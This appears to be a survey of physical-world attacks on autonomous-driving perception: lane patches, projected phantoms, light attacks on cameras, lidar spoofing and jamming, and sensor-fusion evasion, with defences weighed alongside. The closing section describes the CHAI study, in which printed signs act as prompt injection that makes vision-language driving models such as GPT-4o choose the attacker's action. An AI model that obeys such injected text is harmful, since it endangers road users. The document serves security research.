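Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, attacked four main types of lane detector and found that standard accuracy scores did not reflect how well each one resisted attack when used for driving. This is probably because accuracy scores treat the marked points on a line much alike, while steering depends on the line's overall shape. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) proposes measures based on how the car drives as a result of the detection, and tests them with the dirty-road patch.

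*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes a later version of Openpilot in which one large network, Supercombo, predicts the lane lines, the vehicles ahead and the car's own motion. A patch designed for the 2019 lane model would probably need redesigning for this network.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested openpilot on the Comma 3X, a newer version of its dashboard device. The researchers again used a miniature road, but this one had real lane markings, which openpilot detected correctly at the start of each run. They projected strips of light onto the road and moved the device along it. Openpilot detected the strips as lane markings and shifted its estimate of the drivable lane into the opposing lane. Brighter strips caused this error earlier.

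Ordinary road damage can also mislead lane detection. In *LanEvil* (2024), simulated damage made openpilot move more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the threshold Sato and colleagues used for local roads, in 92% of images. This rate seems too high for real driving, since openpilot users had driven more than 100 million miles by 2023 and would have noticed if damaged roads nearly always pushed their cars out of line. The low threshold or the simulated road surfaces may explain much of the difference. Still, lane errors can happen without an attacker, as a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, showed in 2018. A follow-up, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), tests openpilot and LMDrive, a driving model that uses language, in closed-loop simulations and evaluates their final driving decisions.

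Some recent work assumes that the patch works. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving. To study those cases, the researchers inserted errors of the size reported in earlier attacks directly into openpilot's output. This is a reasonable way to compare safety functions, but it can't show how often a patch would fool the current network.

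End-to-end driving models may have no separate lane-detection step to attack, so researchers target the planned path or the steering itself. *Beyond Crash* used patches designed to make the model turn left, go straight or turn right. In its physical test, the vehicle had instructions to drive straight while a phone screen showed it a sequence of these patches. The paper reports that the vehicle completed the attacker's full sequence in both test environments. A changing screen gives an attacker more control than a fixed mark on the road, but a phone-sized display suits a small test vehicle better than a car at normal speed.

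*Off the Rails* (2026) found a different failure in planners that generate several possible paths and choose among them. On recorded driving scenes, its physical-style patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the planners never left the road or drove the wrong way. One planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its performance to the patches but did much worse when the researchers altered the image digitally. It may therefore have resisted the patches more because it is hard to find one pattern that works across many scenes than because the planner is generally robust.

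## Projected images and false depth

A projected or displayed image, called a phantom, can be an ordinary picture, whereas most of the stickers and road patches described so far carry patterns designed to fool a neural network. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system, 2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University made a Tesla Model X brake for a projected pedestrian and stop for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in an advertisement. Other teams have manipulated the light that reaches a camera or the distances that software calculates from its images, though mostly in simulation or on stationary equipment.

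### Why a flat picture can pass for an object

In training, an object detector learns which outlines, edges and colours go with each label, and these are much the same for a projected pedestrian as for a real one. If the training images include no projections labelled as fakes, the detector never has to learn the difference. A driver would also notice that a stop sign makes no sense in the corner of an advertisement, but a detector that only matches appearances does not check whether objects fit their surroundings.

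Other sensors could check what the camera detects. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and a projected pedestrian has no depth for them to measure, but the car braked anyway. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" policy of relying on the camera when the other sensors find nothing. They inferred this from the car's behaviour, but such a policy would make sense.

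Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian and the radar does not. Let $p$ be the probability that the pedestrian is real, $C_h$ the cost of failing to brake for a real person and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_b$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_h}.$$

If failing to brake for a real person is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ that the person is real is above 1%. Failing to detect anyone on radar could push $p$ that low only if the radar were very good at finding pedestrians. In Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a 2020 WIRED article, Ben Nassi similarly said that a system that ignores whatever its other sensors can't confirm will probably have some accidents.

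### What the cars did

The researchers tested the Model X, with two generations of Autopilot computer (hardware 2.5 and 3), and the Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera and small display that warn the driver but cannot brake or steer. Both products were on sale at the time.

| Phantom | System | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto a road | Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5 | Braked from 18 to 14 mph |
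| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Tesla Model X, hardware 3 | Stopped in the road |
| Speed-limit sign projected from a drone | Mobileye 630 PRO in a Renault Captur | Displayed the false limit |
| Road sign in a video advertisement | Mobileye 630 | Displayed a false notification |

None of these four tests made a car steer, although one of the researchers told WIRED that a phantom might cause a swerve.

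For the pedestrian test, the researchers closed a road and set the Tesla's cruise control to 18 mph. The car slowed by only 4 mph in this test, although the WIRED article says that the researchers made a Tesla stop for a phantom pedestrian. The slowdown shows that the phantom made the car brake, but it was far from an emergency stop.

The billboard test had a larger effect. For *Demo* (2021), a short paper, the same team added a stop sign to a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. With Autopilot on, the car registered the stop sign and stopped. However, the television stood in the middle of the road, so the car might have braked anyway. Repeating the test with the unaltered advertisement would show how much of the response came from the stop sign. A real billboard would also be much larger and stand to one side of the road.

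In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues used a drone to project a 90 km/h sign onto a building beside a street with a 30 km/h limit. The only effect was a warning, with the Mobileye display changing to 90 as the car drove past. In separate tests with a projector on a tripod, the device accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes. The attack worked at every hour the researchers tried, but best in the evening and at night. They also concluded that when the device saw a speed limit that doesn't exist on real roads, it displayed a similar real one instead of ignoring it. Their results only partly support this, because the device displayed 70 for a projected 71, for example, but ignored 15 of the 21 numbers they tried.

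Published accounts disagree about how briefly a phantom can appear and still fool a Tesla. The project page says that a stop sign lasting 125 ms stopped the car, while *Demo* gives 500 ms for the advertisement that stopped it. In a separate test, the researchers projected stop signs onto a screen in front of a Model X for 24 different durations, and the car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms. The WIRED article gives a matching 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 ms) for the Mobileye device, so the project page's 125 ms figure probably belongs to the Mobileye.

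A phantom must appear for 0.42 seconds to be detected reliably, though shorter ones may sometimes work. People can also see an image that brief, so the researchers wrote software to place the sign in a part of the advertisement where viewers were less likely to look.

Tesla told the researchers, much as it had said about the lane stickers, that drivers must stay attentive. The researchers replied that many drivers do not. Even an attentive driver can respond only after the car has started to brake, and by then the braking may have surprised the driver behind. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives insisted that the drone test had exposed no vulnerability, because the camera had seen a picture of a sign and accepted it. They said the same image recognition would be good enough for a semi-autonomous car, which could check it against other data such as GPS. Their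 defence is reasonable for a device that only informs the driver, but the safety of a car that acts on signs would depend on how strict those other checks were.

Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that the attacks would not have worked on most driverless cars because those cars had lidar. The researchers did not test such cars. His argument is convincing for the pedestrian, since lidar would have detected only bare road. Attackers can spoof lidar too, but that takes different equipment. His argument is weaker for the stop sign, because lidar would have detected a real, flat screen. To reject the sign, the car would have needed a map, or software that could detect that the sign was part of a larger rectangle.

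Both products are old, so the results do not show how a current Tesla would respond. Still, cars on sale have continued to mistake flat pictures for signs. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), a Mobileye 630 PRO read a printed advertisement as a traffic sign, so an attacker may not need to break into a digital billboard. The DiffSign posters of 2025 fooled the sign displays of two production cars in 97% of runs. *bAdvertisement* also shows a Tesla mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, an error no attacker caused.

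### Checking whether an object is real

The Ben-Gurion researchers also built a phantom detector, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera. After the ordinary detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks examine different evidence:

- The context network sees the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
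- The light network checks the brightness of the sign, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The depth network examines how the picture moves as the car drives.

A fifth network combines their findings and decides whether the sign is real.

The depth check works because near objects move across the image faster than distant ones. Let $x$ be a stationary point's distance from the centre of the image, $Z$ its distance ahead of the car and $v$ the car's speed. On a straight approach, the point moves outwards at

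$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{v\,x}{Z}.$$

A real pedestrian is closer to the car than the street behind, so the pedestrian's outline moves faster across the camera image than the background next to it. A pedestrian projected onto a wall is at the same distance as the wall, so the two move together. This difference is less useful for detecting projected road signs, because real signs are also flat. A sign projected onto a flat wall may look normal to the depth network, so detection depends on the other three networks.

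In tests on recorded images, GhostBusters identified 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task identified 97.6%, missing four times as many as the committee. The phantoms fooled seven existing sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, and adding GhostBusters cut the average success rate to below 1%. Each check took 1.2 ms on a desktop graphics processor, which is fast enough for a moving car if its own computer has similar computing power to spare.

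The test found no false rejections, but it was too small to rule them out, and a car that ignores a real stop sign creates a new danger. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs and been independent, zero errors would rule out only error rates above about one in 1,700, at 95% confidence. A car that passes 100 signs a day could still reject a real one every few weeks. The actual bound is looser, because many of the images showed phantoms and images from the same drive look alike.

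An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and designs around it, could change the picture and its brightness, or choose a smoother surface in a more plausible place. But the attacker cannot make a flat surface move like a solid object, and headlights or sunlight can wash out a projection. It is also harder to satisfy four checks than one. When the researchers tried eight white-box methods of fooling the networks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than that of any single network.

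A digital billboard gives the attacker a smooth surface, controlled brightness and a position beside the road. GhostBusters was trained and tested on phantoms from a projector, collected on drives past nine surfaces, so its reported accuracy may not hold for screens. Its networks were trained to assess road signs, so they do not cover projected pedestrians.

### Attacking the camera with light

Light can also falsify a camera's image without forming a recognisable picture. Some cameras record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In the earlier study *Invisible Reflections*, an attacker reflects an infrared laser off a sign so that the camera records a bright mark where a driver sees a normal sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the laser spot with an infrared display on the sign, which draws images with quickly moving lights. The attacker can change the image or switch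 it on for a chosen car.

That attack targets a sign classifier. Against a car on sale, it would first depend on whether the camera picks up infrared light. A filter that blocks infrared would weaken the attack, but some driver-assistance cameras use infrared to see better at night, and a filter would take away that benefit. The image would then have to get past the detector, tracker and sign memory, as a sticker does.

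Attackers can use flickering light to exploit the way many cameras read their sensors. A rolling-shutter camera records one row of pixels after another, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice brightens some rows and leaves others dark. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used the resulting stripes to make an image classifier for everyday objects give an answer they had chosen, with success rates of up to 84%. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to road signs.

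A newer attack interferes with the camera before any recognition software receives the image. Many cameras capture bright and dark areas in one scene by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The merging relies on the light staying constant between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed lamp to vary the light between exposures. When a pulse falls mainly in one exposure, the exposures are inconsistent, and the merged image can come out too dark even though the lamp added light.

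The clearest evidence comes from a home security camera. A third of its images were at least 80% darker under the pulsed lamp than under a steady one. In all ten trials, the camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as though the scene were too dark. Neither a steady light nor a randomly flashing one ever caused this, so the timing of the pulses mattered. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images.

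For the road test, Domeke and colleagues parked a car running openpilot on a comma 3X, which is sold to the public, and aimed the lamp straight at it from a few metres away. In 23 of 100 images, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. In the worst image, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and partly disappeared in glare. Openpilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but it displayed neither under the pulsed light.

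The missing path could mean that openpilot had lost the obstacle, or that it had detected a bad image and stopped planning. Domeke and colleagues did not record its internal state and do not claim that the car would have driven wrongly. In this test, they also compared the pulsed lamp only with the lamp switched off, so ordinary dazzle might explain much of the effect. In the indoor tests, more than a quarter of images from a camera running without HDR also lost at least half their brightness.

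Range and daylight limit the attack further. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, which a car at 30 mph covers in 0.75 seconds. By day, the attack changed the image by less than about 8% even at the closest distance. To shine a lamp from directly in front of a moving car, a person would have to stand in its path.

Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that is inconsistent with the others before merging the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, this identified the corrupted exposure every time and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. But they corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and their unoptimised software added 109 ms per image, more than twice the 50 ms available to a camera that records 20 images a second. Some newer sensors capture the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same time, which removes the time gap that the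 attack exploits.

### The painted wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, painted a foam wall to look like the road behind it and drove a Tesla Model Y at it on Autopilot. The car hit the wall at 40 mph, as Robertson (2025) reports in *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD*. It did not slow down, according to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*. A Lexus fitted with Luminar lidar avoided a collision in all six of Rober's tests, which also included fog and heavy rain.

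The wall was a hiding attack because its picture concealed a real obstacle, whereas a phantom pedestrian is an obstacle that isn't there. Braking for anything the camera detects offers no protection when the camera shows an open road.

The camera images contained evidence of the wall. By the formula above, a point on a wall 40 m ahead moves outwards by about 45% per second at 40 mph, while a point on a real horizon 1 km away moves by less than 2%. A system that measured this motion well could have detected the wall without lidar. Autopilot either did not make this comparison or did not act on the result in time.

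Critics quickly called the test fake or pointed to ties between Rober and a lidar company, NDTV reported. Rober released raw footage in which Autopilot disengaged 17 frames before the impact, and said his feet had not touched the pedals. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, 17 frames lasted 0.57 seconds, during which the car travelled about 10 m. A car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph. So Autopilot was still on when the car got too close to the wall to stop in time, whatever caused it to switch off later.

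A more serious objection is that Rober tested only Autopilot. According to The Express Tribune, critics said that the video blurred the difference between Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving. ZME Science notes that Full Self-Driving also relies on cameras, so it could have the same weakness, but its software could make better use of the motion in the images. The test compared one driver-assistance product, in a Tesla on sale to the public, with one demonstration vehicle, a Lexus carrying a lidar supplier's technology. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classes the event as a hazard, not an incident, since it harmed nobody.

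### Pictures that rise from the road

Street artists paint distorted pictures on the ground that look solid from one particular spot. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) used this illusion, called anamorphosis, to make detectors report an object on an empty road. Shuvo and Hossain chose the picture using an old detector, YOLO v2, and tried it on four others in the CARLA simulator. It fooled the detectors in over 90% of images under the best conditions, but rain and darkness made it less effective.

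The illusion started to work only when the car was within about 10 m. Shuvo and Hossain argue that this leaves no time for a safe manoeuvre and forces the car to brake hard, risking a rear-end collision. But the short distance also limits how much the car can slow down. A car that starts braking at 6 m/s² from 30 mph, 8 m before the picture, is still doing about 20 mph when it reaches the picture. If a tracker first takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the object, the car reaches the picture at about 24 mph. A following driver would have to react to a sudden loss of 6 to 10 mph, not to a full stop, unless the car kept braking after the illusion ended.

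Those figures assume that the car brakes. The reported success rates are per frame, and the experiments did not use a physical road surface or a commercially available car.

### Stripes that change a distance

Some vehicles and robots measure depth with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the shift between the two images, the object's distance is

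$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

To find $d$, the software takes a small piece of the left image and searches the right image for the best match. On a surface with regular stripes, several positions match almost equally well. If the stripes repeat every $s$ pixels, the software may return $d+s$ instead of $d$ and place the surface too close, or return $d-s$ and place it too far away. For an object 10 m away with a true shift of 30 pixels, an error of 10 pixels gives a distance of 7.5 m or 15 m.

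In a test on a real vehicle, a team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, University of Florida, 2026). The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of that car closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error, so the weakness matters even without an attacker.

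The tests took place at a controlled site, and the announcement does not name a production model or give the success rate, speed or size of the distance error. *DepthVanish* (2025) suggests that a repeated pattern does not automatically cause a large error. A patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the result, with an estimated distance of 7.1 m for an object 7 m away. *DepthVanish* achieved a stronger effect only by optimising the pattern's structure. Rampazzi's team reports that a small pattern can be enough if someone places it well. Measurements from their full study, due at a security conference in November 2026, may show how common such cases are.

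Overestimating a distance could be more dangerous than underestimating it, because the car may brake too late. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. The researchers tested it with Baidu Apollo, which slowed and started to change lanes for an ordinary vehicle ahead. They concluded that the texture posed a severe safety risk. Apollo is a development platform, so a production car that also has radar might still detect the vehicle.

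Rampazzi's team developed defences that target the matching step. For conventional algorithms, the defence recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing a wrong match. For AI models, the team changed the model instead of adding more striped examples to its training data. Both approaches could also reduce errors caused by ordinary fences, so manufacturers have a reason to adopt them even if they expect no attacks.

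## Lidar, combined sensors and models that read text

Lidar can expose a painted wall or a projected pedestrian, but an attacker can aim a laser at it to erase a real object from its data. In 2021, researchers designed an object that both a lidar and a camera usually failed to detect. Some newer driving models can treat printed words beside the road as instructions, a weakness that ordinary sign detectors lack.

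### How a lidar gains or loses points

If the echo of a lidar pulse returns after time $t$, and $c$ is the speed of light, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

$$D = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

A light pulse takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reach an object 20 m away and return. The lidar repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, a 3D picture of the surfaces around the car. Software then searches the cloud for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

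An attacker can overwrite an echo by firing a stronger laser pulse at the lidar. To create a false object, the attacker has to place many points consistently, so they need to know when the lidar fires and in which direction. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m. Even well-placed points may not be detected as an object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed false points to Baidu Apollo in several ways and never produced an obstacle, partly because a real car reflects many more points over a wider angle.

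Hiding an object can take less precision. The attacker floods the lidar with pulses, much as in radio jamming, so the readings in that direction become random and the object's points disappear.

Attackers can also disrupt lidar without lasers. *MirrorDrift* (2026) summarises experiments in which mirrors added false points or removed real ones. In others, reflective sheets removed the echoes from the ground and left artificial shadows that software mistook for objects. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to change a lidar's output. Some vehicles also use lidar to work out their own position, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports misleading a robot's positioning system over a long drive.

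### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, lidar attacks had worked only in tests where the attacker was at most 15 m away and the target was stationary, moved alongside the attacker or approached at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried such attacks at ordinary road speeds and presented the results at the 2025 NDSS conference in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Two members of the team also co-wrote the dirty-road study.

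Their roadside device has an infrared camera that finds the lidar by the light it emits, a motor that keeps the device aimed at the moving car, and a set of lasers. They set it up beside a straight, flat private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the device from about 110 m away, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The pedestrian they tried to hide stood 10 m from the device and, for safety, 2 m outside the car's lane.

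They tested two lidars this way, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. Only the Hesai has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own echoes. The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The detection rates without an attack come from separate runs.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: detected without attack | Livox: attack success | Hesai: detected without attack | Hesai: attack success |
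|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox result is strong because, without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 m, so the attack clearly caused the misses. It kept the pedestrian hidden almost continuously down to 20 m, and a car braking at 6 m/s² from 60 km/h needs about 23 m to stop. Later detection could still reduce the harm, since a car that starts braking 15 m from the pedestrian would hit at about 36 km/h instead of 60.

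The Hesai figures are harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack succeeded in 50% of scans, but the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans without an attack, so it is unclear whether the laser made any difference. The effect is clear from 40 to 70 m. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate at close range to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so didn't fire.

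No driving software controlled the car in these tests. The researchers separately ran closed-loop tests of Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, on a small development vehicle. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, the device added a false wall ahead of the vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped and stayed still while the attack continued. The paper gives no success rates for the closed-loop tests.

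Sato and colleagues think it very likely that the same crashes could happen at high speed. They have good evidence for each step, but nobody has shown the steps together. The self-driving vehicle had an older lidar with a predictable scan and detected obstacles with lidar alone. A commercial driverless vehicle could have other sensors and private safeguards, and before publishing, the researchers warned companies that use lidar. They also say their device is costly and can follow a target only horizontally, so it needs a flat road and a known lidar height.

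### Lidars that recognise their own pulses

Two features of newer lidars make these attacks harder. The first, timing randomisation, varies when the lidar fires. If an attacker cannot predict the firing time to within 100 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 15 m and no longer form an object. According to Sato and colleagues, randomisation defeats the kind of attack behind the false wall. It does not stop jamming, which needs no exact timing.

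Pulse fingerprinting helps protect a lidar from jamming. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, apparently with a coded gap between them, and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. An attacker who fires fast enough will sometimes match the gap by accident, but firing faster overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its pulses. In stationary tests, ordinary jamming removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with this feature. A third lidar's fingerprint was so simple that ordinary jamming erased everything in the target area.

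The researchers got around the stronger fingerprints by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Indoors, this version removed 96% to 100% of the points. It needs better equipment and some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing, so fingerprinting still makes an attack harder.

Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Strengthening the coding with extra pulses would either raise the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or leave less power for detecting distant objects. Detecting the attack may be more practical, because jamming leaves an unusual random pattern in the point cloud. *From Lab to Road*, a journal article by the same team (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers detection. A car that detects jamming can slow down, which makes a collision less likely but still lets an attacker disrupt traffic.

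### What a second sensor can check

Sensor fusion should help because an attack on one sensor often leaves the others working. How much it helps depends on how the software handles conflicting readings.

Suppose an attack makes the camera miss a real object with probability $m_c$, while the lidar misses it with probability $m_l$, independently. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, the chance of missing it is

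$$P(\text{miss}) = m_c\,m_l.$$

If the software requires both sensors to agree, the chance is

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1-(1-m_c)(1-m_l).$$

If the camera misses an object 90% of the time and the lidar independently misses it 5% of the time, a car that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the object 4.5% of the time. A car that requires both sensors to agree misses it 90.5% of the time. Requiring agreement works better against false objects, because it blocks a phantom that only the camera detects. A designer with two sensors therefore has to give up some protection against either hiding attacks or appearing attacks. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, an attacker has to fool two sensors to hide an object or create a false one.

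Real systems rarely combine sensors by a simple vote. Some match the lists of objects from each sensor and apply hand-written rules. Others pass camera and lidar data to one neural network, which learns how much weight to give each. If that network relies mostly on lidar, a working camera may not correct a lidar error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists this reliance on lidar as a condition for a removal attack, which hides an object, to cause a collision. The object must also stay hidden almost continuously while the car is close to it.

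Adding more lidars may give less extra protection than expected. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so probably only one lidar covers each part of the scene.

A camera also cannot check everything that a lidar reports. It records a point's direction but not its distance. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at

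$$x = \frac{fX}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Doubling both $X$ and $Z$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so a false lidar point behind a real car can line up perfectly with that car in the image. Duke University's *WARNING* describes an attack that uses this gap. A few false points in front of or behind a nearby car shifted the system's estimate of its position by several metres, while the camera image seemed to agree. Earlier work had found that a system could reject lidar points that were wildly out of place in the camera's view.

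*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines a projected image with false lidar points so that the camera and lidar both detect the same false object. The researchers simulated the effects on the sensors and did not build the attack equipment. On a road, an attacker would have to keep a projector and a laser aligned and synchronised as the car moved, which is much harder than running either one alone. Defenders can also look for interference directly. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports that a small onboard computer detected laser attacks on cameras and sensor fusion with over 90% accuracy.

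### One shape that two sensors miss

Multiplying the camera's miss probability $m_c$ by the lidar's miss probability $m_l$ gives the probability that both miss an object only if the two misses are independent. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) violated that assumption with a single object. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the position of the lidar points, whereas a sticker changes the object's colours, which barely affects lidar.

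This white-box attack started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and made small changes to its surface. After each change, software calculated how the object would look to the camera and lidar, and how strongly the fusion system would still detect it. The search continued until the system missed the object. The result can look like a slightly worn or broken cone.

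The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time against the fusion systems in Apollo and Autoware, in tests on 100 recorded driving scenes for each of three object types. Objects designed for one system worked on another about 75% of the time on average. Those systems were open-source, and a private one could differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed their objects. Their test on a full-size vehicle covered only lidar, which missed one of the objects in 107 of 108 scans. Their physical test of camera and lidar together used a miniature setup, in which the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. They tested for crashes only in simulation, where a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The damage from a real crash would depend on what the object was made of and whether the collision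 caused another one.

The attack was also limited to cameras and lidar. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* extends the idea to systems that include radar. heise online's *Study* reports that researchers at the University of Florida found three vulnerabilities in thermal cameras that natural or deliberately placed heat sources can trigger.

### More cameras and end-to-end driving

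Many newer perception systems combine several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map-like representation of the area around the car. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern that disrupts this representation, then printed it and covered a full-size Audi with it. In black-box tests on real images, the pattern eliminated an average of 51.18% of the detections made when the car had its normal paint.

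Covering a whole car is a large change, and the black-box detectors were closely related to the model used to design the pattern. The researchers tested perception without connecting it to a driving system. Lidar would still measure the car's shape, so a vehicle that combines lidar with cameras could detect it.

An end-to-end driving model might still recover from a bad camera image if its other sensors work. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator by disturbing only the camera images of two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser. The disturbances were blur like that from sound waves shaking a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that made object detectors report things that were not there. The researchers applied all three in software, so the results provide little evidence about whether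 someone could cause them from the roadside.

They used a driving score

$$DS = R \times P,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed. $P$ starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

With blur in every image, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. It still drove about 730 m, but its penalty implies at least ten infractions. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5. When the researchers blurred only one image in 11, about two a second, Transfuser scored 36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. Interfuser scored 70, which corresponds to one red light. So working sensors did not always make up for bad camera images, even when most images were clean. In the stop-sign simulations, by contrast, a few missed detections made no difference once the tracker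 had accepted the sign.

The other results were erratic. Under electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, better than it did without an attack. Its normal score was low because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The tests covered a single 1.1 km route with one reported score per setting, so small differences in traffic and timing may account for much of the variation, and only the collapse under continuous blur is large enough to be convincing.

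Sahu and colleagues say Interfuser resisted attacks better because a separate safety controller limits what its driving model can do. They also built a detector that compares overlapping cameras and consecutive images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the researchers had trained it on the same three kinds of attack used in the test and did not test it against an attacker who knew about the detector.

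An attacker might divert a car rather than crash it. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives in front of the target in a car with a rear-facing camera and a screen on the back. The camera records how the target responds, and software changes the pattern on the screen to correct the target's course. In simulation, this brought the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of routes. A robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice the diversion, but the attacker would have to stay in front of the car for the whole trip.

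### Printed words as instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. DriveLM, for example, gives such a model six camera images and a series of questions about what is ahead and what might happen next. The model then outputs an action, such as braking or turning left.

The model can also read words in the images, and it may follow them as if they came from the developer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University used it against driving systems and drones. They searched for wording and colours that made the model choose the attacker's action across many images of a scene. The attack is black-box, but the researchers assume that the attacker can query the same model and knows the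 developer's standing instructions.

They tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. On the DriveLM scenes used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.8% of the time. The table shows the share of images in which each model chose the attacker's action, both on new DriveLM images and in a test with a small robotic car.

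| Test | Model | No sign | Attack sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New DriveLM scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New DriveLM scenes | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

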